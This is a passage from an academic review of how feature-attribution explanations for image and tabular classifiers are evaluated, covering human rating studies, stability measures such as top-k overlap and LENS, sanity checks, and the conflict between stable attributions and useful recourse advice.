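Mohseni and colleagues identify two biases in people's ratings. People rated the chunky, pixelated maps from LIME lower than the smooth maps from Grad-CAM, and differences in agreement with the masks did not explain this. They also penalised maps more for missing part of the animal than for highlighting the background.

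If people do overlook background highlights, ratings are a poor way to find models that rely on the background. But the evidence for this bias is weaker than it seems. It compares the slopes of two regression lines, −0.12 for maps with large background errors and −0.31 for maps that missed parts of the object. The researchers put error on the vertical axis, so each slope also depends on how much the errors vary. If background errors varied less from map to map, their line would be flatter even if people noticed both kinds of error equally well.

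None of these ratings measured how well participants understood the classifier. Participants did not predict its answers, and Mohseni and colleagues assumed that the maps were faithful to it.

### Opinion scores for distorted images

The Bordeaux group later collected its own ratings. In *Mean Opinion Score as a New Metric for User-Evaluation of XAI Methods*, Yu, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2024) borrowed a procedure from tests of television picture quality, in which viewers rate each picture from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent) and researchers average the ratings. They recruited 31 people aged 18 to 29 and excluded two whose ratings were unusual. They used 300 photographs with noise, blur or changed brightness, each with maps from Grad-CAM, FEM and MLFEM, for a total of 900 maps. The study took each participant more than five hours.

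Participants saw the distorted photograph, one map, the correct labels and the model's prediction. They followed the researchers' rules to judge whether the map was consistent with the prediction. A good map highlighted the true object if the prediction was right and something else if it was wrong.

The rule for wrong predictions would often penalise a faithful map. A model can base its prediction on the right animal and still name the wrong species, like the classifier in an earlier experiment that confused red foxes with kit foxes. A map that correctly highlighted the fox would count as bad.

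Average ratings depended more on whether the model was right than on the attribution method.

| | Grad-CAM | FEM | MLFEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 2.92 | 2.94 | 3.24 |
| Wrong predictions | 2.09 | 1.96 | 1.93 |

The researchers compared the ratings with two faithfulness scores, but not with a stability score. Across the 900 maps, ratings had a rank correlation of 0.61 with insertion and 0.44 with deletion. Yu and colleagues describe both as limited agreement. But a lower deletion score is better, so the positive correlation with deletion means people tended to prefer maps that did worse on the deletion test.

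Model confidence could explain both results. Insertion and deletion scores are areas under a curve of the model's confidence, so they tend to be higher when the model is confident. If the model was also right more often when confident, those images would have received higher ratings too. Calculating the correlations separately for right and wrong predictions would remove part of this effect.

Participants also saw only one map at a time, so the study did not show them how a map changed. But the distorted photographs came from the 2022 study, so the group could check whether people gave higher ratings to maps that differed less from those of the original photographs. The rating rules would complicate the result, because an unchanged map that is on the object goes from good to bad if noise changes the model's answer from right to wrong.

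### Small shifts and top-k overlap

A simpler reason stability scores could fail to predict human judgements is that they may register changes people can't see. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (AAAI 2024), Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) make this argument about top-$k$ overlap, the share of the highest-scoring pixels that two maps have in common.

Suppose the ten highest-scoring pixels in a map form a vertical line one pixel wide, in column 50. After a tiny change to the image, the same line appears in column 51. The overlap between the two maps' top ten pixels is 0, the same as if the line had jumped to the opposite corner. But if the map is 224 pixels wide and 10 centimetres across on a screen, the line has moved by less than half a millimetre, and most people would say the maps were the same.

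The penalty depends on the shape of the highlight. If the top 100 pixels form a 10-by-10 square and the square moves by one pixel, 90 of them still coincide, so the overlap is 0.9. Top-$k$ overlap therefore penalizes methods that produce thin lines and speckle, such as Integrated Gradients, more than methods that produce blobs, such as Grad-CAM. This may explain some of Grad-CAM's lead in the 2026 benchmark by Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar.

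The corrected measures, called LENS, count a pixel as preserved if the other map has a top pixel nearby. Let $S$ be the top $k$ pixels before the change and $T$ the top $k$ after it, and let $N_w$ add every pixel within $w$ steps in any direction, including diagonally. Then

$$\text{LENS-recall}=\frac{|N_w(S)\cap T|}{k},\qquad \text{LENS-precision}=\frac{|S\cap N_w(T)|}{k}.$$

Recall is the share of new top pixels that lie close to an old one, and precision is the share of old top pixels that lie close to a new one. With $w=0$, both equal ordinary overlap. In the shifted-line example, both are 1 when $w=1$.

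Kamath and colleagues also adapt rank correlations, which compare the order of all the pixels, by first replacing each pixel's score with the average of its neighbourhood. They show that this averaging never increases the distance between two maps.

The table shows their results for Integrated Gradients with the top 1,000 pixels. They used $w=2$ for the flower photographs and $w=3$ for ImageNet. The attacks are those Ghorbani and colleagues designed to change the top pixels.

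| Images and change | Top-$k$ overlap | LENS-recall | LENS-precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, random noise | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Flowers, attack | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, random noise | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet, attack | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Much of the apparent damage from random noise on ImageNet was shifts of three pixels or less. The attacks still moved most of the top pixels on ImageNet further than that, so the fragility that Ghorbani and colleagues reported is not just a product of their measure.

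The choice of measure can reverse which model's attribution maps score as more stable. With random noise on ImageNet, ordinary overlap for Integrated Gradients was 0.26 for a normally trained ResNet50 and 0.19 for an adversarially trained one. LENS-precision with a tolerance of three pixels was higher for the adversarially trained model, at 0.80 compared with 0.71.

LENS scores can also be too generous, because they can be high by chance. With $w=3$, each top pixel has a neighbourhood of 49 pixels. If two unrelated 224-by-224 maps each had 1,000 top pixels scattered at random, the expected LENS score would be about

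$$1-\left(1-\frac{1000}{224^2}\right)^{49}\approx0.63,$$

compared with an ordinary overlap of only 0.02. The chance level is lower when the top pixels form clumps, so a LENS score is hard to interpret without knowing how the pixels are spread.

Precision alone can also mislead. Suppose the top nine pixels form a 3-by-3 square. After a change, one top pixel is at the centre of the square and the other eight are on the far side of the image. With $w=1$, all nine old pixels are within one pixel of the one that remained, so precision is 1, but recall is 1/9.

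### Do people see the maps as similar?

Kamath and colleagues surveyed people to check whether LENS is closer to human perception than ordinary overlap is. Participants saw a photograph of a flower with two Integrated Gradients maps, typically one for the original photograph and one for an altered copy, without being told which was which. They judged whether both maps explained the image well, choosing from five answers.

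| Answer | Counted as agreeing with |
|---|---|
| Both maps are similar and explain the image well | LENS |
| Both explain it well but are dissimilar | LENS |
| Only the original map explains it well, and the other is different | Top-$k$ overlap |
| Only the altered map explains it well, and the other is different | LENS |
| Neither explains it well | Left out |

For two pairs of maps where an attack produced the altered copy, 70% and 81% of the counted answers agreed with LENS. For a pair where random noise produced it, 94% agreed. The results do not include the number of participants, but the exact percentages are consistent with 27, 27 and 31 counted answers, respectively.

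These figures do not show that people saw the maps as similar, because the answers counted in favour of LENS included "both maps are good but dissimilar" and a preference for the altered map. People who gave either answer had noticed the change. In one question, more than half of the answers counted in favour of LENS were preferences for the altered map. The survey is better evidence that a map can change visibly and remain plausible. To test perception, the researchers could report the first answer separately, or ask only how similar the two maps look and compare the ratings with both measures.

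### Maps that change with the prediction

Other metrics don't treat every change in a map as a fault. Tan (2025), in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, proposed a score for whether a model's prediction and its attribution map are sensitive to the same parts of an image. Software divides the image into small regions and makes thousands of copies with random regions hidden. For each region $j$, it then computes

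$$P_j=\sum_i\big(1-|\Delta p_i|\big)M_{ij},\qquad E_j=\sum_i\rho(e,e_i)\,M_{ij}.$$

$M_{ij}$ is 1 if region $j$ is visible in copy $i$ and 0 if it is hidden. $\Delta p_i$ is the change in the model's confidence, and $\rho(e,e_i)$ is the rank correlation between the original map and the map for copy $i$. A region has a high $P_j$ if the model's confidence tends to stay the same when that region is visible, and a high $E_j$ if the map tends to stay the same. The score, sensitivity consistency, is the rank correlation between the $P_j$ and $E_j$ values.

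Suppose an image has four regions, and the prediction depends most on the head, then the legs, the grass and the sky, in that order. If the order for the map is the same except that the sky comes before the grass, the score is 0.8. If the prediction depended on the head but hiding the head barely changed the map, the map would score badly, however stable it was.

For the user study, Tan trained an image transformer on ImageNet and showed 21 people images from ten classes, with maps from five attribution methods. Participants rated each map from 0, if it gave almost no information, to 10, if they believed they could fully understand the basis of the model's predictions. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM scored relatively high on both the ratings and sensitivity consistency. Plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and DeepLIFT scored lower on both.

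Tan concludes that the metric agrees with human intuition to some extent. But the evidence is a comparison of only five methods, without a correlation coefficient. The same two methods led on both the metric and the human ratings, which would happen about one time in ten if the two were unrelated. The metric's ranking also changed considerably between datasets. On CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM scored only 0.05, about the same as a random map, while DeepLIFT was best with 0.35. Tan did not collect ratings for those maps, so it is unclear whether people's preferences would have changed in the same way.

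The rating scale measured only whether people believed they understood the model, but Tan's masked images would make that belief easy to test. Participants could look at a map, see a copy of the image with some regions hidden, and predict whether the model would still give the same answer.

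## When stability and usefulness conflict

Many of the experiments described so far can't separate stability from other properties of a map, such as its faithfulness or appearance. Arguments about simple models can separate them, because if we know exactly how a model works, we can determine what a useful explanation would be and check whether a stable method could provide it.

### Maps that ignore the model

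The easiest way to make an attribution method perfectly stable is to have it ignore the input. Xu-Darme and colleagues tested one such method, Fake-CAM, alongside their central blob. It takes a 7-by-7 grid with a 0 in the top-left corner and a 1 everywhere else, enlarges it to the size of the photograph, and returns the same map for every image. Like the blob, it gets a perfect Lipschitz estimate of 0. It also came first on one faithfulness score, which measures how far the model's confidence falls when software hides the low-scoring parts of an image. Fake-CAM gives almost every part a high score, so the software hides almost nothing and the confidence hardly falls.

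A constant map can still be correct. If a model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, its gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every input. The Fake-CAM map and the blob are flawed because they would also be the same for a different model.

Stability scores can't detect this, because they change the input and keep the model fixed. In their 2018 sanity checks, Adebayo and colleagues kept the input fixed and changed the model. They replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, one block at a time starting from the output, and compared the maps for the same image before and after. They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network could only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

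Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially when the researchers randomised the network's weights. Guided Backpropagation barely changed, even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses neither a model nor training data. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks were randomised, but the pattern of positive and negative scores disappeared. This method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so the image remains visible even when the gradients are random.

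Guided Backpropagation also shows that a map can be insensitive to the model and still be unstable. It had the worst Lipschitz estimate of the seven real methods that Xu-Darme and colleagues compared, presumably because its maps follow the details of the image.

A map can pass a sanity check without being useful. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise passes with an almost perfect score. Two noise maps have a covariance of about 0, so their SSIM is close to 0, which the check counts as strong dependence on the model. Pure noise does as well on this check as a constant map does on a stability test. The check therefore unfairly favors noisy methods, such as plain gradients.

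Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure after the usual randomisation, which starts at the output and at first leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can, whether its weights are trained or random, so a faithful map should give the grass a low score in both cases. When they tested faithfulness by blurring parts of images, Guided Backpropagation did much better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients.

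The result of a sanity check can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed the check on these images because its maps highlighted the right object and looked different from those of a random network.

Recent papers still use the checks, but more cautiously. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising the last three layers of a network left SplitLRP's ranking of pixels almost unchanged (correlation about 1.00), but structural similarity (SSIM) fell to about 0.5. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after randomisation, but the overlap between the top-scoring tenths of the original and new maps was only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. A method can therefore pass or fail depending on how researchers compare the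 maps.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient. The principle is sound for any use that concerns the model, such as debugging it, predicting its output or challenging its decisions, because a map that would be the same for every model is useless for these purposes. But failing one check does not prove that a real method produces such maps. The argument also does not apply to a method that is stable because the model itself behaves steadily.

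### When the model itself changes abruptly

Suppose a loan model scores applicants by their income or their savings, whichever is higher, with both scaled between 0 and 1. One applicant has an income of 0.80 and savings of 0.79. Another has an income of 0.79 and savings of 0.80. Both get a score of 0.80. A tiny rise in income would improve the first applicant's score, but a tiny rise in savings would not. The reverse is true for the second applicant. The gradient describes both cases correctly, with (1, 0) for the first applicant and (0, 1) for the second.

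The attributions differ by $\sqrt2$ and the applicants by only $0.01\sqrt2$, so the Lipschitz estimate is 100. A method that always assigned an attribution of 1 to income and 0 to savings would get the best possible estimate, 0, but it would be wrong about the second applicant.

Real networks can cause the same problem. Xu-Darme and colleagues first measured stability with random neighbours of each photograph, then with neighbours chosen to lower the model's score. The Lipschitz estimate rose from 0.64 to 10.51 for plain gradients and from 0.01 to 1.79 for Grad-CAM, while Fake-CAM stayed at 0. The methods may cause some of this rise, but a faithful map also has to change where the model changes abruptly.

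Agarwal and colleagues designed relative stability for such cases. They trained a small network to separate points arranged in circles, and found neighbours that got the same label as the original point even though their hidden activations resembled those of the other class. An explanation that reflects the model should differ between the original point and these neighbours. Relative stability allows for this by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output or hidden activations.

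The output version (ROS) does not help with the two loan applicants. Their scores are identical, so the denominator shrinks to its minimum and the correct explanation looks extremely unstable. The version based on hidden activations might help if the applicants' activations differ enough.

Neither version penalises an explanation for changing too little. If the model changes and the explanation doesn't, the numerator is 0 and the score is perfect. Agarwal and colleagues included random attributions as a control, but not constant ones, which would have exposed this weakness. SmoothGrad was the most stable method in their tests on three datasets of personal records, but we can't tell from those scores alone whether it followed the model or smoothed over real changes.

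Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, change the choice of neighbours instead. Their measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), compares explanations only between inputs that are close to each other and receive similar scores from the model:

$$\text{OSR}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\|e(x)-e(x')\|,\qquad |F(x)-F(x')|\le t,\quad \|x-x'\|\le r .$$

Here $F$ is the logit of the predicted class, and $t$ and $r$ are limits the researchers choose. To find suitable neighbours, they train a separate image generator for each image.

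Kiourti and colleagues tested OSR on pairs of models, one well trained and one poorly trained. For CIFAR-10, the models were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate. Ordinary sensitivity ranked Integrated Gradients as the least stable method for the better model but the fourth most stable for the worse one. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both models. The researchers conclude that OSR measures the attribution method rather than how well the model was trained.

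The ranking may be steady simply because the formula does not rescale the maps, so a method that produces small numbers will look robust with any model. The limit on outputs can also be loose. In the researchers' example images, the logit could differ by up to 5, enough to multiply the odds of a class by about 150 if the other logits stay the same.

OSR doesn't solve the problem with the loan applicants either. Their scores are identical, so OSR treats them as neighbours and counts the correct change in the explanation as a fault. A constant map still gets a perfect OSR score. In the researchers' own tests, SmoothGrad was the second most robust method by OSR but the least faithful, and they ask whether there is a trade-off between robustness and faithfulness.

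Xu-Darme and colleagues propose a measure, Local Surrogate Stability, that does handle this example. It uses the attributions at two neighbouring points to predict the model's score halfway between them, and checks whether the two predictions agree. Halfway between the two applicants, income and savings are both 0.795. The gradients predict 0.795 from either applicant. The method that always credits income predicts 0.795 from the first applicant but 0.805 from the second. The measure divides this gap by the distance between the applicants to score the method.

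| Measure (lower is better) | Correct gradient | Income always 1, savings always 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 100 | 0 |
| OSR, with the other applicant as the only neighbour | 1.41 | 0 |
| Local Surrogate Stability | 0 | 0.71 |

On photographs, Fake-CAM and the central blob scored worse on this measure than all seven real methods. But the measure also ranked those seven methods in the same order as an existing faithfulness score. It does not favor constant maps because it tests whether the explanation predicts the model's behavior, so it is largely a measure of faithfulness.

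Whether an explanation should follow an abrupt change depends on the question it is meant to answer. As the SmoothGrad example showed, the gradient at a single point correctly describes the effect of tiny changes to the input, but a steadier, averaged attribution can be a better guide to the effect of large ones. The experiment by Nofshin and colleagues also suggested this.

### Advice that has to point in a direction

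People affected by a decision often want recourse, meaning advice on what they could change to get a different decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that for some models, no attribution method can always give such advice and also be continuous. Continuity is a weaker requirement than most forms of stability, because it only rules out jumps in the attribution as the input varies, and still allows very steep changes.

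Their running example came from van Erven's frustrating attempts to get a new card for the Dutch railways. Software accepts an applicant's photograph only if the person is clearly lighter or darker than the background. In a simplified version, let $x$ be the difference in brightness, scaled so that the software accepts photographs with $x$ below −1 or above 1. Suppose applicants can change $x$ by at most 1.2.

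| Applicant's position | Lowest reachable value | Highest reachable value | Useful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.7 | 0.7 | Go down |
| −0.1 | −1.3 | 1.1 | Either |
| 0.1 | −1.1 | 1.3 | Either |
| 0.5 | −0.7 | 1.7 | Go up |

An attribution method gives each applicant a score for $x$. A negative score means "go down" and a positive score means "go up". The score has to be negative at $x = -0.5$ and positive at $x = 0.5$. A continuous score must therefore pass through zero, and it can only do so between −0.2 and 0.2, where both directions work. An applicant at that point could succeed by moving either way, but a score of zero indicates neither direction.

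This happens in practice with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. If the model's score is $x^2$, the gradient is $2x$, and averaging leaves it unchanged because the noise cancels out, so the attribution at $x=0$ is zero. Fokkema and colleagues also tried several methods on a picture in which the person and background were equally bright. The gradient methods returned a blank map. One version of LIME gave every pixel the same large positive score, which is no more helpful, because brightening the whole picture does not increase the contrast.

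A method whose advice changes abruptly can help everyone. It could tell applicants below 0 to go down and all others to go up. Two people at −0.01 and 0.01 would then get opposite advice, and both would succeed by following it.

In this example, the continuous method might fail only one applicant, since even a tiny positive score points in the right direction. But people and software often ignore tiny scores. Suppose the score can change by at most 2 for each unit of $x$, and the software hides any score smaller than 0.1. Everyone within 0.05 of the crossing point would get no visible advice. A stricter limit on the score's rate of change would leave more people without advice.

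For the general theorem, let $\delta$ be the furthest a person can move, and $T(x)$ the set of points within reach that would give them what they want. An attribution offers recourse if, whenever $T(x)$ is not empty,

$$e(x)=\alpha\,(y-x)\quad\text{for some }\alpha>0\text{ and some }y\in T(x).$$

The attribution may have any length and point to any available solution. The theorem assumes that a person's satisfaction depends only on the model's output before and after the change. It also assumes that some change in output is good enough when staying put is not, and that people can move freely along some line longer than $\delta$. Under these conditions, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both continuous and always able to offer recourse. The result covers people who can change every feature, people who can change only a few, and people who can move only in certain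 directions.

The conflict need not arise in every model. In the photograph example, it arises only when the limit on how far people can move is between 1 and 2. With a limit of 0.8 instead of 1.2, nobody between −0.2 and 0.2 could succeed, so a score of zero there would do no harm. With a limit above 2, every rejected applicant could succeed by going up, so a constant positive score would work for all of them.

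Fokkema and colleagues give an exact condition for a continuous method to exist when a model has a single feature. Everyone who can get a satisfactory result must fit into one of three groups: "go down", "go up" or "stay put". The "go down" and "go up" groups must not touch, and nobody who has to move can be right at the edge of the "stay put" group. A similar condition holds for models with many features if each person can change only one of them.

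One way around the conflict is to use a simpler model. If the software accepted only values above 1, the advice "go up by $1-x$" would change smoothly and work for everyone who could reach 1. More generally, advice to move to the nearest acceptable input changes continuously if the acceptable inputs form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside it. This is a severe restriction, and even adding the square of a feature to a linear model can violate it.

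Another option is to describe the change as an increase in contrast. This advice would be right for every rejected photograph, and applicants could choose whether to lighten or darken the background.

An explanation could also list every direction that works. In the example, the list would be "down" below −0.2, "down or up" from −0.2 to 0.2, and "up" above that. The list still changes at two points, but it never switches directly from "down" to "up". The options must also be realistic. *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) found that offering several alternatives can make the advice more plausible overall but does not guarantee it.

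*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) instead rates each feature by the share of possible changes to it that would lead to the desired decision. If all changes of up to 1.2 count equally, the score in the photograph example is about 29% at −0.5 and 0.5, and about 17% at 0. The score changes smoothly and never reaches zero for a rejected applicant, but only because it leaves out the direction of the change, so an applicant would learn that brightness is worth changing but not whether to raise or lower it.

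When the purpose is recourse, Fokkema and colleagues put useful advice ahead of stability, which seems right. The theorem has little bearing on a radiologist who uses a heatmap to find a lesion, because that heatmap doesn't have to recommend a change. The theorem also doesn't make instability a good sign, since an attribution can be unstable and still never give workable advice.

### Explanations of the world

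This section has so far assumed that an explanation should describe one model. Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, argues that robustness matters when people also want the explanation to reveal a real pattern in the world. An explanation is robust in this sense if researchers can reach it in several ways that are at least partly independent. It should stay much the same when the input changes slightly, and it should also appear in different models that are about equally accurate.

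The argument for stability comes from the philosophy of science. Measurements are never exact, so an explanation that disappears when someone's recorded income changes slightly may only reflect an error in the record. Agreement between methods is also evidence that they are right. If three methods each have a 20% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8%.

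Independence is the weak point, because models trained on the same data can all inherit the same error. Hancox-Li acknowledges that it is unclear to what extent equally accurate models count as independent.

Agreement between explanations is also weak evidence if they could not have disagreed. Fake-CAM gives the same map for every model, so its agreement across a hundred models would provide no evidence about the world. Researchers therefore need to know that an explanation depends on the model before they treat agreement across models as evidence.

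Good models often disagree about which features matter. Hancox-Li describes work by Dong and Rudin on a set of almost equally accurate models that predict whether defendants will reoffend. In models that gave more weight to race, criminal history mattered less, and vice versa. A single model in which race hardly matters is therefore weak evidence that race is unimportant in the data. A perfectly stable attribution for that model would not strengthen that evidence, because the disagreement is between models.

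*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) gives some evidence that steadier models can yield better explanations of the data. In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit in one half and a meaningless pattern in the other, and only the digit determined the label. Gradient maps for ordinary networks highlighted both halves, apparently because the digit appeared in either half across the dataset. Maps for adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. These maps would be more useful for learning what distinguishes the classes, but they would not explain an ordinary network's decisions.

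One objection to Hancox-Li is that people debugging a model need to know what it does, whether or not it matches the world. Hancox-Li accepts this when the goal is to check that a model works as its designers intended. But developers also use explanations to decide which data to collect or how to combine features in the next version, and a pattern that appears in only one of many good models is a poor guide to those decisions.

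Another objection is that most machine learning models predict outcomes without representing their causes. Hancox-Li replies that such models can still suggest which features interact, which scientists can then test by other means. This is a good defence of using explanations to generate hypotheses, but a robust explanation is still not evidence of a cause, because several models could all rely on the same proxy.

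The world also contains abrupt changes. Water behaves very differently at −0.1 °C and 0.1 °C, and an explanation that changed only slightly between the two would miss the most important fact. Hancox-Li argues that similar cases have similar explanations, with only a few exceptions, mainly chaotic systems, but thresholds are common in physics, law and medicine. Agreement between good models is therefore better evidence of a real pattern than smoothness across inputs. If several models place a jump at the same point, the jump may well be real.

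This conflict is hardest to resolve when a person has been refused a loan. Rudin sees having many good models as an advantage, because an expert can choose one that is easy to understand and fits what is known about the subject. The lender could then explain exactly how that model produced the decision. Hancox-Li objects that the lender could also choose the model with the most acceptable explanation, such as one that appears to give race little weight. Someone without technical training might take that explanation as a justification and never learn that equally accurate models have different explanations.

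Both sides have a point. To challenge the decision or change the outcome, the applicant needs an accurate account of the model that refused them, even if that account fits no other model. To judge whether the decision was justified, they also need to know whether its reasons apply in other good models. Showing them several explanations may not be enough. Hancox-Li notes that when Lakkaraju and Bastani gave people a tool for exploring different explanations of a model, most of them did not trust the tool.
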